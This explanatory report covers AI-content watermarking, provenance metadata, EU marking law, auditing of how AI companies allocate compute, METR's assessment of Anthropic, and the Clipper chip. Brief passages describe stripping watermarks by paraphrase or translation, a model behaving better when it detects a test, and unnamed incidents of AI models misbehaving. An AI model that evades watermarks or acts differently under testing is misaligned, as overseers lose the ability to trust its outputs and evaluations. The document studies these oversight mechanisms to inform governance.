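Suppose 130 of 200 tokens are favoured and g is 0.5. Unmarked text would have about 100 by chance, so z = 30 / √50, or about 4.2. Unmarked text would score that high roughly once in 100,000 times. Short texts don't contain enough evidence. In a 40-token text with the same share of favoured tokens, 26 out of 40, z is only 1.9, which unmarked text would reach about once in 35 times.

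Editing weakens the mark. If someone replaces half of the 200 tokens, about 65 of the surviving tokens are favoured and about 50 of the new ones are favoured by chance, so the total is 115 and z falls to 2.1. z falls further if each split depends on the preceding token, because replacing a token then also disrupts the check on the next one.

### The watermark in Gemini and Claude

Google has marked text from its Gemini apps with a method called SynthID-Text since 2024, and Anthropic uses a version of it for Claude models released after 2 August 2026. The model draws several candidate tokens with their normal probabilities, so the method doesn't have to raise any scores. The key assigns each candidate a number, and the next token is chosen through a series of knockout rounds in which higher numbers win. The detector averages the numbers across the text instead of counting favoured tokens.

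Anthropic's *How Claude’s text watermark works* (2026) compares watermarking to playing Monopoly with the digits of pi instead of dice. The moves are as unpredictable to the players as they would be with dice, but someone who knows the digits can recognise the game afterwards.

Many users objected that the watermark would spoil Claude's output, especially its code, and some cancelled their subscriptions. *Watermarks Without Verification* (Nemecek, Chaudhary and Ayday, 2026) tested the public version of SynthID-Text on two small open-weight models. In its tests on 500 questions, the watermark changed the prose of the answers no more than rerunning the model with a different random seed did. On 364 programming problems, one model's share of correct answers fell from 63.8% to 60.7%, and the other's did not fall.

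Detection was the bigger weakness. When set to wrongly flag 1% of unmarked text, the detector found 39% of marked 200-token passages and 56% to 59% of marked 400-token passages. On code, it did little better than guessing, though the Commission's guidelines exclude source code from the marking duty, which Nemecek and colleagues assume covers it. A company's own detector may do better, because the researchers used a simple one and could not test the systems that Google and Anthropic run.

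Outsiders also cannot check Anthropic's assurance that the watermark carries no identifying information. Nemecek and colleagues point out that a company using one key for everybody would look the same from outside as one using a different key for each customer. They want accredited auditors to inspect how companies manage their keys.

Light editing usually leaves a text watermark detectable, but paraphrasing with a second model greatly weakens it and translation destroys it. In theory, an attacker who can judge the quality of a text and keep generating rewrites can remove any watermark that does not degrade the text.

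### What a 1% error rate means

Even a detector that wrongly flags only 1% of human-written texts as AI-generated will flag about 10,000 in every million.

The share of the detector's flags that are wrong depends on the base rate, here the share of texts that come from the model, as it does with the software that recognises AI training. Suppose the million human texts are student answers of about 200 tokens, and 50,000 answers from a watermarked model are mixed in. At the 39% detection rate, the detector finds 19,500 of the AI answers, and about one flag in three is on an answer that a student wrote. If only 10,000 answers came from the model, it finds 3,900, and almost three flags in four are wrong.

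If a university raised the threshold to 4.2, the z-score in the worked example, it would flag about 10 of the million human texts but would probably miss most short AI answers. Longer texts reduce this trade-off but don't remove it. Google's public detector has two thresholds and returns "uncertain" for scores between them, which reflects the uncertainty better than a forced yes or no. No company has published error rates for its deployed watermark at this scale.

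Even when a detector correctly finds a watermark, the person accused of using AI to write the text may have written the original. According to Anthropic, Claude's watermark cannot distinguish text that Claude wrote from text that Claude heavily edited, and a translation by Claude carries the watermark because Claude chose every word. A student who wrote an essay in Polish and had Claude translate it would get the same result as one who asked Claude to write the essay.

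Commercial AI detectors, which look for stylistic habits instead of using a key, have the same base-rate problem. Researchers have found that they also flag people writing in a second language more often, because a limited vocabulary looks predictable. OpenAI withdrew its own detector in 2023 because of low accuracy. The operator of a watermark can at least choose the false-positive rate in advance for text written without a model.

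### Signed records of where a file came from

Images, audio and video can carry provenance metadata, a signed record inside the file. The main standard comes from the Coalition for Content Provenance and Authenticity (C2PA), an industry group, and companies show it to users as "Content Credentials". It works roughly like this:

1. The camera, editing program or AI generator writes a manifest, a list of statements about where the file came from, how somebody edited it and whether AI was involved.
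2. It calculates a short fingerprint of the content, which changes if the content changes, and adds this to the manifest.
3. It signs the manifest with a secret key. A certificate shows whose key it is.
4. Anyone's software can later check the signature, recalculate the fingerprint and compare the two.

Leica's M11-P, released in October 2023, was the first consumer camera to attach a provenance record to its pictures, according to *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* (2026). Such a record can hold much more information than a watermark, which usually identifies little more than the model that made the content. A newspaper could use the record to see which camera took a picture, when, and how it was later edited.

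But a picture with a valid record can still mislead. A camera that signs its photographs will also sign one of a staged scene, or of an AI image on a screen. *Verifying Provenance of Digital Media* (2026) stresses that C2PA was not designed to determine authenticity and that some of its advocates have oversold it. The fingerprint also skips certain parts of the file, so someone could alter them without invalidating the credential.

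The record is also very easy to lose, even when nobody intends to deceive. A screenshot makes a new file from what is on the screen, without the manifest. Social media platforms routinely compress uploads and strip their metadata, including the record, to save bandwidth and protect privacy.

A platform could treat every file without a record as suspect, but then honest photographers would need records too. *From Forensics to Ecosystems* (2026) observes that this policy assumes a fairly centralised environment where nobody is trying to cheat and the tools are available everywhere. Most cameras and editing programs still produce files without such records.

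A better fix is to combine the manifest with a watermark. A watermark in the pixels can hold a short number that survives compression, and a platform can use that number to look up a stored copy of the manifest if the original is lost. *Media Integrity and Authentication* (2026) recommends this use of watermarks. It also warns that anyone can paste the Content Credentials logo onto a picture, so viewers should rely on a check of the credentials rather than on the logo.

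### How often the marks get through

A viewer sees a label only if the generator marks the file, the mark survives the upload, and the platform reads it and displays something. Researchers have measured failures by both generators and platforms. *Adoption of Watermarking Measures for AI-Generated content* (Rijsbosch, van Dijck and Kollnig, 2025) examined image generators before any EU duty applied. Indicator, a publication that investigates online deception, has posted AI content on Instagram, LinkedIn, Pinterest, TikTok and YouTube to see what the platforms label.

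| Date | Sample | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Early 2025 | 50 image generators | 19 (38%) added a machine-readable mark, and 9 (18%) a visible one |
| October 2025 | 516 posts on the five platforms | The platforms labelled 169 (33%) |
| March 2026 | More than 200 images and videos on the same platforms | LinkedIn and Pinterest labelled 67%, YouTube about half, TikTok about a third, and Instagram 15 of 105 images (14%) |
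| August 2026 | 13 companies with AI generators | 7 had no public detection tool |

The 38% probably understates how much AI imagery carried a mark, because a small phone app counts the same as ChatGPT. Of the ten companies that ran their own models, eight marked their images. Apps built on other companies' models did so much less often. Many of them used models from Stability AI or Black Forest Labs, whose software can add a watermark, but Rijsbosch and colleagues often could not find it in the apps' images. The most common mark was metadata, which is the easiest kind to lose. Users could also remove visible marks in five of the nine systems that used them, for instance by paying for a subscription.

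The platform figures are more worrying because major companies ran both the generators and the platforms. For the March test, Indicator made its images and videos with tools from Google, Meta and OpenAI and posted them on platforms that had promised to label such content. Incompatible formats partly explain the missing labels. According to IPTC, which maintains a standard field for photo metadata, Meta's generator wrote its tag in that field, and Instagram recognised some of these images, but LinkedIn, TikTok and YouTube did not. Some platforms also read C2PA records for internal purposes but show users nothing.

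These problems are fixable, and all the platforms except Instagram labelled a larger share in March than in October. The detection tools are less advanced. In August, Indicator and the human rights group WITNESS found that only one company's public detector recognised every test image from that company's own generator.

### What the law now requires

Article 50(2) of the EU's AI Act requires providers of AI systems that generate audio, images, video or text to mark the output in a machine-readable form and make it detectable as artificial. A mark without a means of detecting it therefore does not comply. The technical solution must be "effective, interoperable, robust and reliable", as far as this is technically feasible.

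The duty to mark AI-generated content has applied to new systems since 2 August 2026. Systems already on the EU market before that date had until 2 December to comply. Fines can reach €15 million or 3% of worldwide turnover, whichever is higher (Jarovsky, *New AI Act Ban Takes Effect Today*, 2026).

Under the European Commission's guidelines, summaries and face swaps need a mark, but source code, spelling corrections, minor colour adjustments, AI translations and messages that only machines will read do not.

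A separate rule, Article 50(4), requires organisations that use AI to make deepfakes (realistic but false images or recordings of people, places or events) to disclose that the content is artificial. For text, the duty covers only published text that informs people about matters of public interest. According to Barnes & Thornburg, a law firm, it does not apply if a person has genuinely reviewed the text and somebody takes editorial responsibility.

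Companies can show compliance by following a voluntary code of practice on AI-generated content, which is separate from the code for general-purpose models. Independent experts wrote it, and the Commission published it in June 2026. About 190 organisations had signed by the end of July, although Indicator counts only 82 that signed the part about marking and detection. A company that does not sign has to convince national authorities that its own methods are adequate.

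Freshfields' *EU AI Act Unpacked #33* (2026) sets out the code's main technical demands:

- Images, audio and video generally need two layers of marking, since no single technique meets all four legal requirements. In practice these are signed metadata and an invisible watermark.
- Free-form text needs only a watermark, and only if it is longer than 200 tokens.
- Detection must in principle be free, although providers with fewer than a million monthly users may charge for heavy use.
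- By 2 February 2027, the different companies' watermark detectors must work together, for example through a shared service or a readable "signpost" in the content that names the right detector.

Kalina Bontcheva, one of the experts who led the drafting, has said that watermarks harm quality only in very short texts and that a threshold of 200 tokens, about 150 words, was discussed with the major providers (relayed in Uuk, 2026, *The EU AI Act Newsletter #109*). That threshold may protect quality, but in tests by Nemecek and colleagues, a text just long enough to need a watermark escaped detection 61% of the time.

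The deadline for connecting the detectors matters to anyone who checks content for a living, because a fact-checker with a suspicious image currently has to try each company's tool in turn, and a negative result rules out only that company. Access is also uneven. Anthropic has opened its text detector to regulators, journalists, researchers and some other organisations, but not yet to the general public. This restriction makes it harder for forgers to test their edits against the detector, but it also prevents most people from checking a suspicious text.

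California's AI Transparency Act took effect on the same day as the EU duty. It applies to AI providers that are accessible in the state and have at least a million users. Like the EU duty, it requires a public detection tool, so the seven companies without such a tool in August appeared to be breaking the law. India, South Korea and Vietnam have adopted rules on AI labels or are about to bring them into effect.

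The EU requires the companies that generate content to mark it, but much of the failure that Indicator measured occurred on the platforms. The Commission's guidelines only encourage platforms to preserve marks and help people identify them, so many viewers would still not see a label even if every generator complied fully.

### Whether imperfect marking is worth having

Marking does little to stop people who are determined to deceive. They can take a screenshot, paraphrase the text or run an open-weight model with the watermark switched off. Supporters reply that most people who make AI content aren't trying to deceive anyone and will leave the marks in place.

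The reply is right about ordinary use. Suppose a feed contains 700 photographs, 270 AI images from people who are not trying to deceive anyone, and 30 deceptive AI images without marks. If the platform labels 67% of the 270, the best rate in Indicator's test, it labels 181 images. AI images then make up about 15% of the 819 unlabelled images, down from 30% before labelling, so viewers can better tell which images are artificial.

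But all 30 deceptive images are among the unlabelled ones, where they now make up 3.7% instead of 3%. If viewers start to assume that unlabelled images are real, the labels could make the deceptive ones more convincing. A platform that labels AI content should therefore avoid suggesting that everything else is authentic.

Imperfect marking works best for filtering AI-generated text out of training data. A developer that wrongly discards 1% of human texts loses almost nothing, whereas a university that wrongly accuses 1% of its students of using AI does serious harm. The developer can also tolerate missing some AI text, and few people have a reason to disguise AI text to get it past the filter. The main difficulty is that each developer can detect only its own watermark until companies share their detectors.

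For a school or employer, a detection from the same tool is at most a reason to ask the writer about drafts and sources.

Someone who fakes a video of a candidate on the eve of an election, the kind of case that worries legislators most, will probably leave no mark to find. In such cases, evidence about the real event is more useful. A newsroom can give its photographers cameras that digitally sign their images, and check the original files before any platform compresses them. Editors can then compare a video from an unknown source with authenticated pictures, although this doesn't prove the video false.

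## Checking that the rule was followed

Anyone with the right detector can check a published picture for a watermark, but most rules for AI developers concern what happens inside a company's data centres, where outsiders can't look. Suppose a company promises to use at most 15% of its computing power to make its models more capable. Its customers, competitors and government will see the same website and products whether the true figure is 15% or 50%.

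Verification means showing someone who does not simply trust the developer that such a claim is true. How much evidence is enough depends on who that person is.

### Who has to be convinced

The company's own leaders may be the first who need convincing that the rule was followed. A chief executive who signs the promise doesn't know what a thousand researchers and their AI agents ran last week, and some employees may have reasons to hide it. But leaders can open any file and question any employee, so they mostly need to make sure the company keeps good records.

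A regulator can demand a company's records and punish lies if a law gives it the power, but the company's staff understand those records far better than the regulator does. The regulator also has to keep the company's secrets.

A rival state has to assume that the company and its government are both prepared to lie. No court will help it, and the company will not want to show it anything. It needs evidence that would be reliable even if the other side were cheating, and that reveals almost nothing beyond whether the rule was followed.

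A signed statement from the head of computing might satisfy a board of directors, but a regulator would want the logs behind it, and a rival government would ignore the statement.

### Evidence and the access it needs

| Evidence | Access the checker needs | Cost | Main obstacle |
|---|---|---|---|
| Published figures | None | A few days of reading | Law: few rules say which figures a company must publish |
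| Black-box tests | Sending the model inputs and reading its outputs | Testers' time and some computing | Permission, if the company hasn't released the model |
| Internal records | Logs, documents and staff | Weeks of specialist work | Secrecy |
| Signed hardware reports | Chips and software set up to produce them | New procedures in every data centre | Technical, if the owner might tamper with the chips |
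| Proofs about training | Stored data, code and intermediate versions of the model | From about 1% of the training compute to many times all of it | Technical |

A published figure proves only that the company was willing to state it. In August 2026 Anthropic said publicly that AI had sped up its research considerably, though less than twofold. Brinsa (2026), in *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted*, reports that the private version of the same document put the central estimate just below two and said a figure above two seemed plausible. METR, the evaluation organisation, read the private version and calculated 1.97 from one of its leading indicators. The public statement was accurate, but readers could not have told from it how close the speedup was to twofold.

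Published evidence can also be too weak to support a conclusion that is correct. METR (2026) reviewed Anthropic's February 2026 risk report and agreed that the company's models were very unlikely to cause a catastrophe by automating research. METR based its agreement partly on other evidence, including its own tests, because the report's staff survey was too small and too loosely worded to support the conclusion. Anthropic's summary of the survey had also counted one missing answer as a "no".

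Many claims are too vague to check. Cotra (2026) argues in *Evidence about risk should be transparent* that AI companies' claims about the risk of losing control of their systems are too imprecise to verify or disprove. Cotra, who works at METR but was writing independently, thinks outside investigators should first produce and publish much more evidence about the risk. A promise about 15% of computing power is more precise, although somebody still has to define what counts toward the 15%.

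Black-box tests give better evidence about what a model does. If testers try 300 times to make a model take a forbidden action and never succeed, they can be 95% confident that such attempts succeed less than 1% of the time. This holds only if other attempts resemble theirs and the model doesn't behave better when it detects a test. The tests give almost no evidence about how a company divides its computing power.

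Companies can choose to give testers access to unreleased models. For METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* (2026), Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI each provided their most capable internal models, along with the models' raw written reasoning.

### How many records to check

An auditor with access to internal records can test the 15% claim directly. But a large developer may run millions of jobs a month, so the auditor can read only a sample. The chance of finding at least one false record in a random sample follows the same formula as the chance that an agent cheats at least once in many runs.

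If 1% of the records are false, an auditor who checks 300 of them has a 95% chance (1 − 0.99^300) of finding at least one false record. If only 0.1% are false, the auditor needs about 3,000 checks for the same chance. The total number of records hardly matters, so 300 checks work about as well on 10 million records as on 100,000.

How the auditor picks records matters much more. Suppose that ten records in a million are false, but they cover jobs that used 1% of the company's computing power. If every record is equally likely to be picked, 300 checks have only a 0.3% chance of finding any of the ten. If the auditor picks records in proportion to the chip-hours they cover, the chance is 95%.

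The formula also assumes that the auditor recognises every false record they read. An auditor who recognises only half of them has a 78% chance of success with 300 checks and needs about 600 to get back to 95%.

Sampling can check only the records that exist. To find work that nobody logged, the auditor needs a total from another source. For example, 100,000 chips can supply 33.6 million chip-hours in two weeks. If the logs account for 31.9 million, the chips were either idle or doing unlogged work for the other 1.7 million, and the auditor has to find out which. The number of chips should also come from someone other than the company, such as the manufacturer or an inspector who has walked through the data centre.

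### Evidence from the hardware and the training run

A chip can help verify some of the records. When a program starts, the hardware computes a short fingerprint of the software and signs it with the chip's secret key, as in a location check. The checker compares this fingerprint with that of the software the company declared. A match shows that a genuine chip loaded that software, so the company can't easily log one program and run another. Advanced chips such as Nvidia's H100 can already sign reports about their own control software.

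Nvidia designed this feature mainly for customers who rent chips and want to protect their data from the cloud company. A regulator faces a harder problem, because the party being checked owns the building, the chips and the tools to open them. Even an accurate report doesn't show what the software is for, and it covers only the chips that the regulator knows about.

The most demanding kind of evidence concerns the training run. The developer saves a copy of the model at regular intervals and publishes fingerprints of each copy, the code and the data, so that it can't change them later without being detected. A checker then picks some intervals at random, repeats the training for those intervals and compares the results with the saved copies.

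Suppose a developer divides a run of 10^26 FLOP into 1,000 intervals and the checker repeats ten of them, chosen at random. If the developer falsified 30% of the intervals, the checker has a 97% chance of picking at least one of them. If it falsified 1%, the chance is only about 10%. The original run takes about 70 million hours on H100s, so repeating 1% of it takes about 700,000 hours. At $2 an hour, the check costs $1.4 million, compared with $140 million for the run.

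Chips do not always add numbers in the same order, so repeating the training gives slightly different results, and the checker has to decide how large a difference to accept. The checker also needs the training data and code, which are among the company's most valuable secrets. A zero-knowledge proof shows the checker that a calculation is correct without revealing the data. But producing the proof takes far more computing than the calculation itself, so researchers have been limited to small models. Neither method shows that the company did no other training elsewhere.

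### Counting computing power by purpose

Companies have begun to make claims about pacing that outsiders can't check. After a series of incidents in which AI models misbehaved, OpenAI and Anthropic both reported slowing their reinforcement learning to improve safety, as Cotra notes. Outsiders can't tell from a released model how much its developer slowed down. In September 2026 Anthropic also committed to stronger independent assessment and signed a White House accord in which companies promised to work with outside auditors or evaluators, according to its *An update on independent evaluators* (2026).

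The proposal by Dean and Larsen to audit how companies divide their compute would make such claims checkable. It has four steps:

1. The company logs every job on its chips. For research jobs, the record gives the owner, the type of chip, the time, the code and the data, and any AI agent that started the job.
2. People and AI models classify the jobs by purpose. The company converts the hours of different chips into a common unit, such as hours on an H100, and estimates how much capacity stood idle.
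3. The company publishes the totals, perhaps every two weeks, with its method, its likely error and any discrepancies that the auditor could not resolve.
4. An independent auditor verifies the disclosure.

Dean and Larsen illustrate the result with two imaginary disclosures, one from a company developing AI at full speed and one from a company that has slowed down.

| Use of computing power | Full speed | Slowed down |
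|---|---|---|
| Improving capabilities, including customer use that feeds into training | 66% | 20% |
| Serving customers | 19% | 51% |
| Checking for misuse | 4% | 11% |
| Other research, such as safety | 4% | 11% |
| Idle | 7% | 7% |

The company would also describe perhaps 30 projects that it had not counted towards its capabilities total, drawn at random in proportion to the compute they used. If 10% of the compute used by these uncounted projects went to improving capabilities, there would be a 96% chance that at least one of the 30 descriptions covered such a project. If only 1% did, the chance would be 26%, rising to 98% over 13 disclosures in six months. A reader would still have to recognise from the description that the project improved capabilities.

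Dean and Larsen want companies to publish the figures in documents where false statements can be punished. They suggest starting with the safety framework that California's SB 53 requires and moving later to financial disclosures. Executives who could be liable would probably check their own staff more carefully, so the system would also help convince the company's leaders that the figures are accurate. The system could still fail if the executives themselves lied, or if teams gradually relabelled their work without anyone deciding to deceive.

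Customers' privacy also limits the audit. Under some customers' contracts, the AI company keeps no transcripts, so the log can record how much text the model processed but not what it was about. In the slowed-down example, serving customers takes more than half of all computing power. An auditor could read more of the customers' text only if the customers with these contracts agreed to change them or a law overrode them.

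Lifland (2026) argues in *Verified Compute Allocation Disclosures as a Foundational Governance Tool* that nearly every other way of pacing AI needs the same accounts of how companies use their computing power. If companies agree to wait before using a new model for research, for example, an auditor has to confirm that none of their internal jobs is running it. Anthropic's promise to delay pretraining by six weeks means little unless somebody can rule out a pretraining run in every data centre the company uses. An auditor therefore has to check that the visible computing power matches the company's claim and that the company has no more that the auditor can't see.

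### How much error a limit can bear

Dean and Larsen estimate that auditors could hold the error to about 6% even if companies tried hard to defeat them, assuming extra auditing measures on top of the basic system of logs, classification and disclosure. They consider the basic system too weak to verify a slowdown, which would give companies much stronger reasons to cheat. The 6% is a forecast about a proposed system, and they say they are not very confident in any detail of the proposal.

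Whether a 6% error is acceptable depends on how large a cut the rule requires. Dean and Larsen propose a cap of 15%. If the error is 6% of all the company's computing power, a company that reports 15% might be using 21% for capabilities. That is well over the cap, but less than a third of the 66% in the full-speed example. If the rule only required a cut from 66% to 60%, an error of the same size could hide that a company had changed nothing.

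By their rough estimate, a 15% cap starting in January 2027 would delay an "intelligence explosion", in which AI systems rapidly build ever more capable successors, by about a year. They think a year is probably too short to prevent an AI takeover, and would use it to set up a more durable policy.

### What counts as capabilities work

Auditors also need to know which jobs count towards the 15%. Suppose a safety team builds a model that finds mistakes in another model's reasoning. The team wants to catch misbehaviour, but the company could also use the tool to train a better reasoner.

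Dean and Larsen would apply the cap to any work that improves capabilities at all, even if it also helps safety, so the cap would cover this project. That makes it harder to disguise capabilities research as safety research, but it also means some useful safety work has to compete for the same 15%.

Westover and Sheffield (2026), in *How should we define “capabilities activities” for the purpose of pacing?*, set three requirements for a definition. Limiting the activities it covers should slow AI progress substantially. This should remain true when companies adjust or redescribe their work to escape the definition. Reasonable experts should also mostly agree on how to classify a given activity, even if they disagree about how much it contributes to AI progress.

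Counting everything an AI company does would meet all three requirements. Westover and Sheffield reject that definition because they want companies to be able to use their remaining computing power for safety, and they want outsiders to keep their access to the models. They think this access spreads power and knowledge of what the models can do. Under their alternative, it is much better to count a harmless project than to miss one that speeds up AI, and activities that use very little computing power can be ignored. If auditors found the boundary too hard to apply, they could drop the exemptions for narrow safety work and product development.

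An auditor may know exactly what the team ran and still not know how to classify it, so better logs can't settle these cases. Having several experts classify the same projects separately, before any limit takes effect, would show how serious the problem is. If they disagreed about projects that used 10% of the computing power, there would be little reason to trust a promised error of 6%.

### What METR saw at Anthropic, and what it could publish

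In November 2026 the outside evaluator METR reported on one of the most detailed examinations of an AI company's records so far. Its *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) examined how much AI was speeding up research at the company. The equivalent of about two and a half full-time staff worked on it from 12 August to 29 October and held about 15 interviews, according to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026).

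The data covered pretraining, reinforcement learning, training compute, the scores of unreleased models and forecasts for a future model, according to METR's list, which Mowshowitz (2026) quotes in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*. METR controlled its methods and conclusions, but Anthropic could refuse individual requests. Brinsa reports that METR neither requested nor received access to the unreleased models, so it relied on Anthropic's records of how they performed.

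METR is funded by donations and takes no payment for its assessments, though AI companies give it access and free use of their models, according to the Associated Press report by Chan and Huamani (2026), *Anthropic is rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls*. This makes METR more independent than an auditor who depends on the company's fees, but it still needed an invitation.

METR concluded that Anthropic was probably improving its models about twice as fast as it had between March 2024 and October 2025, at least on well-specified tasks. Growth in training compute did not explain the change. METR guessed that AI was responsible for about 80% of the acceleration.

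The figures behind "about twice" leave a lot of room:

| Calculation | Speed relative to the earlier period |
|---|---|
| METR's main analysis of capability scores | 1.9 times (95% confidence interval: 1.5 to 2.8) |
| Other reasonable ways to analyse the same scores | 1.1 to 2.9 times |
| With models from all developers included | 1.4 times |

More openness wouldn't remove this uncertainty, because much of it comes from the measurement. Lorica (2026) points out in *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* that much of the evidence also involves tasks with clear answers, which may not reflect more complicated work. Anthropic's staff said in informal polls that the best internal model made them about 12 times faster at their own work. METR treated this as very loose evidence, because a researcher can set up an experiment in an hour and then wait weeks for a training run.

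The 80% figure, by contrast, is METR's judgement, and readers can't see some of the evidence METR used to choose between explanations. Anthropic had the right to redact any non-public information, and METR says Anthropic removed a majority of the evidence METR found most informative. The company said the redactions were "aimed at removing confidential information that could accelerate other AI developers". METR kept the right to say where a redaction affected its conclusions, so readers at least know where evidence is missing.

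Giving reviewers more access did not lead to more openness. About two weeks earlier, Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026) had much less access for their *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*, but Anthropic redacted nothing from it.

| METR's work | What it saw | Redactions |
|---|---|---|
| Study of four companies, February to March 2026 | Each company's most capable internal models and their raw reasoning | None that mattered to the conclusions, except where the report notes them |
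| Review of misalignment risk at Anthropic, October 2026 | One internal report | None, though Anthropic could have vetoed the review |
| Assessment of AI's effect on research at Anthropic, November 2026 | Internal data and about 15 interviews | Most of the evidence METR found most informative |

Anthropic's Sam McCandlish admitted that the redactions made METR's work harder to check, but argued that the details were commercially sensitive and could show other companies how to do research faster. For anyone who wants to slow AI down, the second is a good reason not to publish the details, but it is a much weaker reason to withhold them from a regulator that must keep them confidential. Mowshowitz relays a suggestion by the journalist Kelsey Piper that Congress subpoena Anthropic, a step that would need no new technology.

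Cotra had warned in September about relying on an evaluator's judgement in this way. If evaluators publish only their verdicts, outsiders can't tell a careful investigation from a friendly one. Competing companies also learn about one another's safety practices mainly from what they publish, so secrecy slows work on common standards.

The missing evidence matters because it bears on whether Anthropic has met the threshold for "dramatic acceleration" in its own safety policy. Cotra (2026) explains in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now* that Anthropic meets it when progress is twice as fast as the best sustained rate before AI contributed much, and AI is plausibly the cause. The company wrote in its filing to go public that it "may imminently meet" the threshold. Cotra, who did not work on the assessment or see the unredacted version, thinks Anthropic has already met it.

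METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) agreed that the models Anthropic had in mid-July posed a low risk of catastrophe, but found it plausible that they had already crossed the company's early warning threshold. A threshold of two is hard to enforce when the best estimate is 1.9 and the confidence interval runs from 1.5 to 2.8. The policy could assign the burden of proof in advance, for example by treating the threshold as crossed unless the company can show that the figure is below two.

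Access has improved since METR began. In October, Anthropic announced that it had started giving a METR team access similar to an employee's and that METR would publish the results of its risk assessments. Anthropic still intends to keep some information private, including commercially sensitive details of compute and training. It can also change these terms, whereas an inspector with legal powers would not need its consent.

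### Checks between rival states

The AI Futures Project recommends turning a national slowdown into an international one as early as possible. AI Frontiers' *An International AI Slowdown Is Ready Whenever Politicians Are* suggests that inspectors start with the jobs that use the most computing power and check whether they are for capabilities research. This is a sensible use of a few inspectors, because a training run that occupies 30,000 chips for three months is hard to overlook and needs far fewer checks than a million small jobs. But developers also improve algorithms through many small experiments, which inspectors would have to sample.

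To judge what a job is for, an inspector normally has to read its code and data, and no government will let a rival's inspectors copy those. Nuclear arms-control researchers faced a similar problem and designed instruments that examine a warhead and show only a green or red light. The inspector learns whether the warhead matches its description, but nothing about its design. An equivalent for AI would be a computer, examined by both sides, that reads the logs and code and reports only whether the job complied. Building a computer that two hostile governments both trust is a difficult technical problem.

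Other parts of the work depend mainly on agreement. Inspectors can count the chips in a declared data centre, compare the number with sales records and look for undeclared sites by their electricity use and heat. To do this, they need visas, access to buildings and a treaty that sets out what happens when the numbers don't match. The title of the AI Frontiers article is about half right, since politicians could start the counting soon, but nobody has a proven way to show a rival what the chips are being used for without revealing secrets.

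Time may be the tightest limit. *Can governments quickly and cheaply slow AI training?* estimates that some of the measures needed might take around a year to put in place. After two years of work on verification, governments might also be able to build more robust security features into chips. Dean and Larsen expect their cap to gain only about a year. If governments began work on verification only after signing an agreement, they might spend most of that time relying on each other's word that they were complying. They could start sooner, without a treaty, by testing the methods at data centres whose owners volunteer.

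## Deciding who controls the mechanism and what to leave to institutions

Whoever builds a mechanism also has to decide who will control it, and the people it governs may not trust whoever is chosen. The US government ran into this problem in 1993 with the Clipper chip, which encrypted telephone calls but let the police listen in.

### The Clipper chip

In 1992 AT&T announced a telephone device that would encrypt calls so well that no one could tap them. Matt Blaze, then a researcher at the company, recalls in *Key Escrow from a Safe Distance* (Blaze, 2011) that the National Security Agency (NSA) hurriedly designed a replacement, the Clipper chip, whose encryption the police could decrypt. The government persuaded AT&T to use it by agreeing to buy many of the devices. Other manufacturers were free to ignore Clipper, but the law restricted exports of strong encryption as a munition, and the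 government offered to let them export products that used the chip.

The system worked as follows:

1. Each chip had a serial number and a secret "unit key". The government kept a copy of the key, split into two shares held by different agencies.
2. When a call began, the two phones agreed on a session key to encrypt it.
3. Each chip encrypted a copy of the session key with its unit key and sent it in a 128-bit block, the Law Enforcement Access Field.
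4. Police tapping the line opened the block with a "family key" common to all the chips, and read the serial number.
5. The two agencies supplied their shares for that number. Together the shares gave the unit key, which unlocked the session key and so the call.

The police combined the shares by comparing them bit by bit, writing 1 where they differed and 0 where they matched. Shares of 1011 and 0110 gave the key 1101, and neither share alone revealed anything about the key.

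The textbook *Applied Cryptography* lists the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) as one of the two agencies holding key shares and the Justice Department as the holder of the family key. The Treasury held the other shares. All three belonged to the executive branch, so the split protected better against a dishonest employee than against abuse by the administration itself.

Police access depended on each phone sending a genuine block. The receiving chip would not decrypt a call without a block, but it didn't have the other phone's unit key, so it could test only a 16-bit checksum. A checksum of that length has 65,536 possible values, so a made-up block would pass about once in 65,536 attempts. The NSA had given Blaze a card containing a related chip, and he found that a program could keep trying blocks until one passed. The caller could then talk securely to any Clipper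 phone, while the police recovered nothing. A 32-bit checksum would have made the search 65,536 times longer, but the serial number and session key already filled the block's other 112 bits.

*Applied Cryptography* describes another weakness. A caller could send a block from somebody else's phone, so that the police would attribute the call to the wrong person. Even a guilty defendant could claim in court that this had happened.

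NIST (1994) replied that the designers had known a user could defeat the access feature, but only with "substantial time and trouble". This defence is fair for careless criminals, but organised ones needed only one person to write a program to do this, and could also buy a different product.

Blaze thinks the scheme would have failed even without the flaw. The database of keys was an attractive target for spies, and Clipper required special hardware just as software was making encryption almost free. Only AT&T produced a full product with it. Clipper was defunct by 1996, and by the end of the decade the government had relaxed its export rules.

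The police coped with encryption better than they had predicted. Blaze reports that in 2010 they encountered it in six of 3,194 wiretaps, and that it never stopped them from getting the evidence, because they could usually find an unencrypted copy on somebody's computer. Those figures predate the spread of encrypted messaging apps, so they are weak evidence about wiretaps today.

### Who can operate, change, inspect and switch off a mechanism

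Clipper's designers thought hard about who could operate the system but much less about the other powers over it. Those powers also matter for an AI chip that reports its location.

| Power | Clipper chip | Location check on an AI chip |
|---|---|---|
| Operate | Police, with the help of both agencies | Whoever runs the servers and sees the results |
| Change | Nobody after the sale, because the rule was in the hardware | Whoever can sign an update to the chip's firmware |
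| Inspect | The NSA and people it chose, since it kept the cipher secret until 1998 | The chip maker and anyone it admits |
| Switch off | Buyers could choose another product, but had no official way to disable police access | The chip maker or a government, unless the owner may refuse the check |

The power to change a mechanism is easy to overlook. A chip that only signs a random number today could be updated to stop working on command. In July 2025 China's internet regulator summoned Nvidia over claims that its H20 chips had "backdoor" risks and could be tracked or disabled remotely. Nvidia denied that the chips had any backdoor. CSIS compares the episode with the Clipper chip, which foreign competitors exploited by promoting their alternatives on privacy and national independence.

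Comparing a location check to Clipper overstates the intrusion, because Clipper exposed the content of calls and a location check exposes a rough distance. Beijing also had an interest in promoting Chinese chips. But buyers could not verify Nvidia's denial, because they had no way to inspect the chip. They would have more reason to trust it if independent laboratories could examine the firmware and owners could refuse updates that added new functions.

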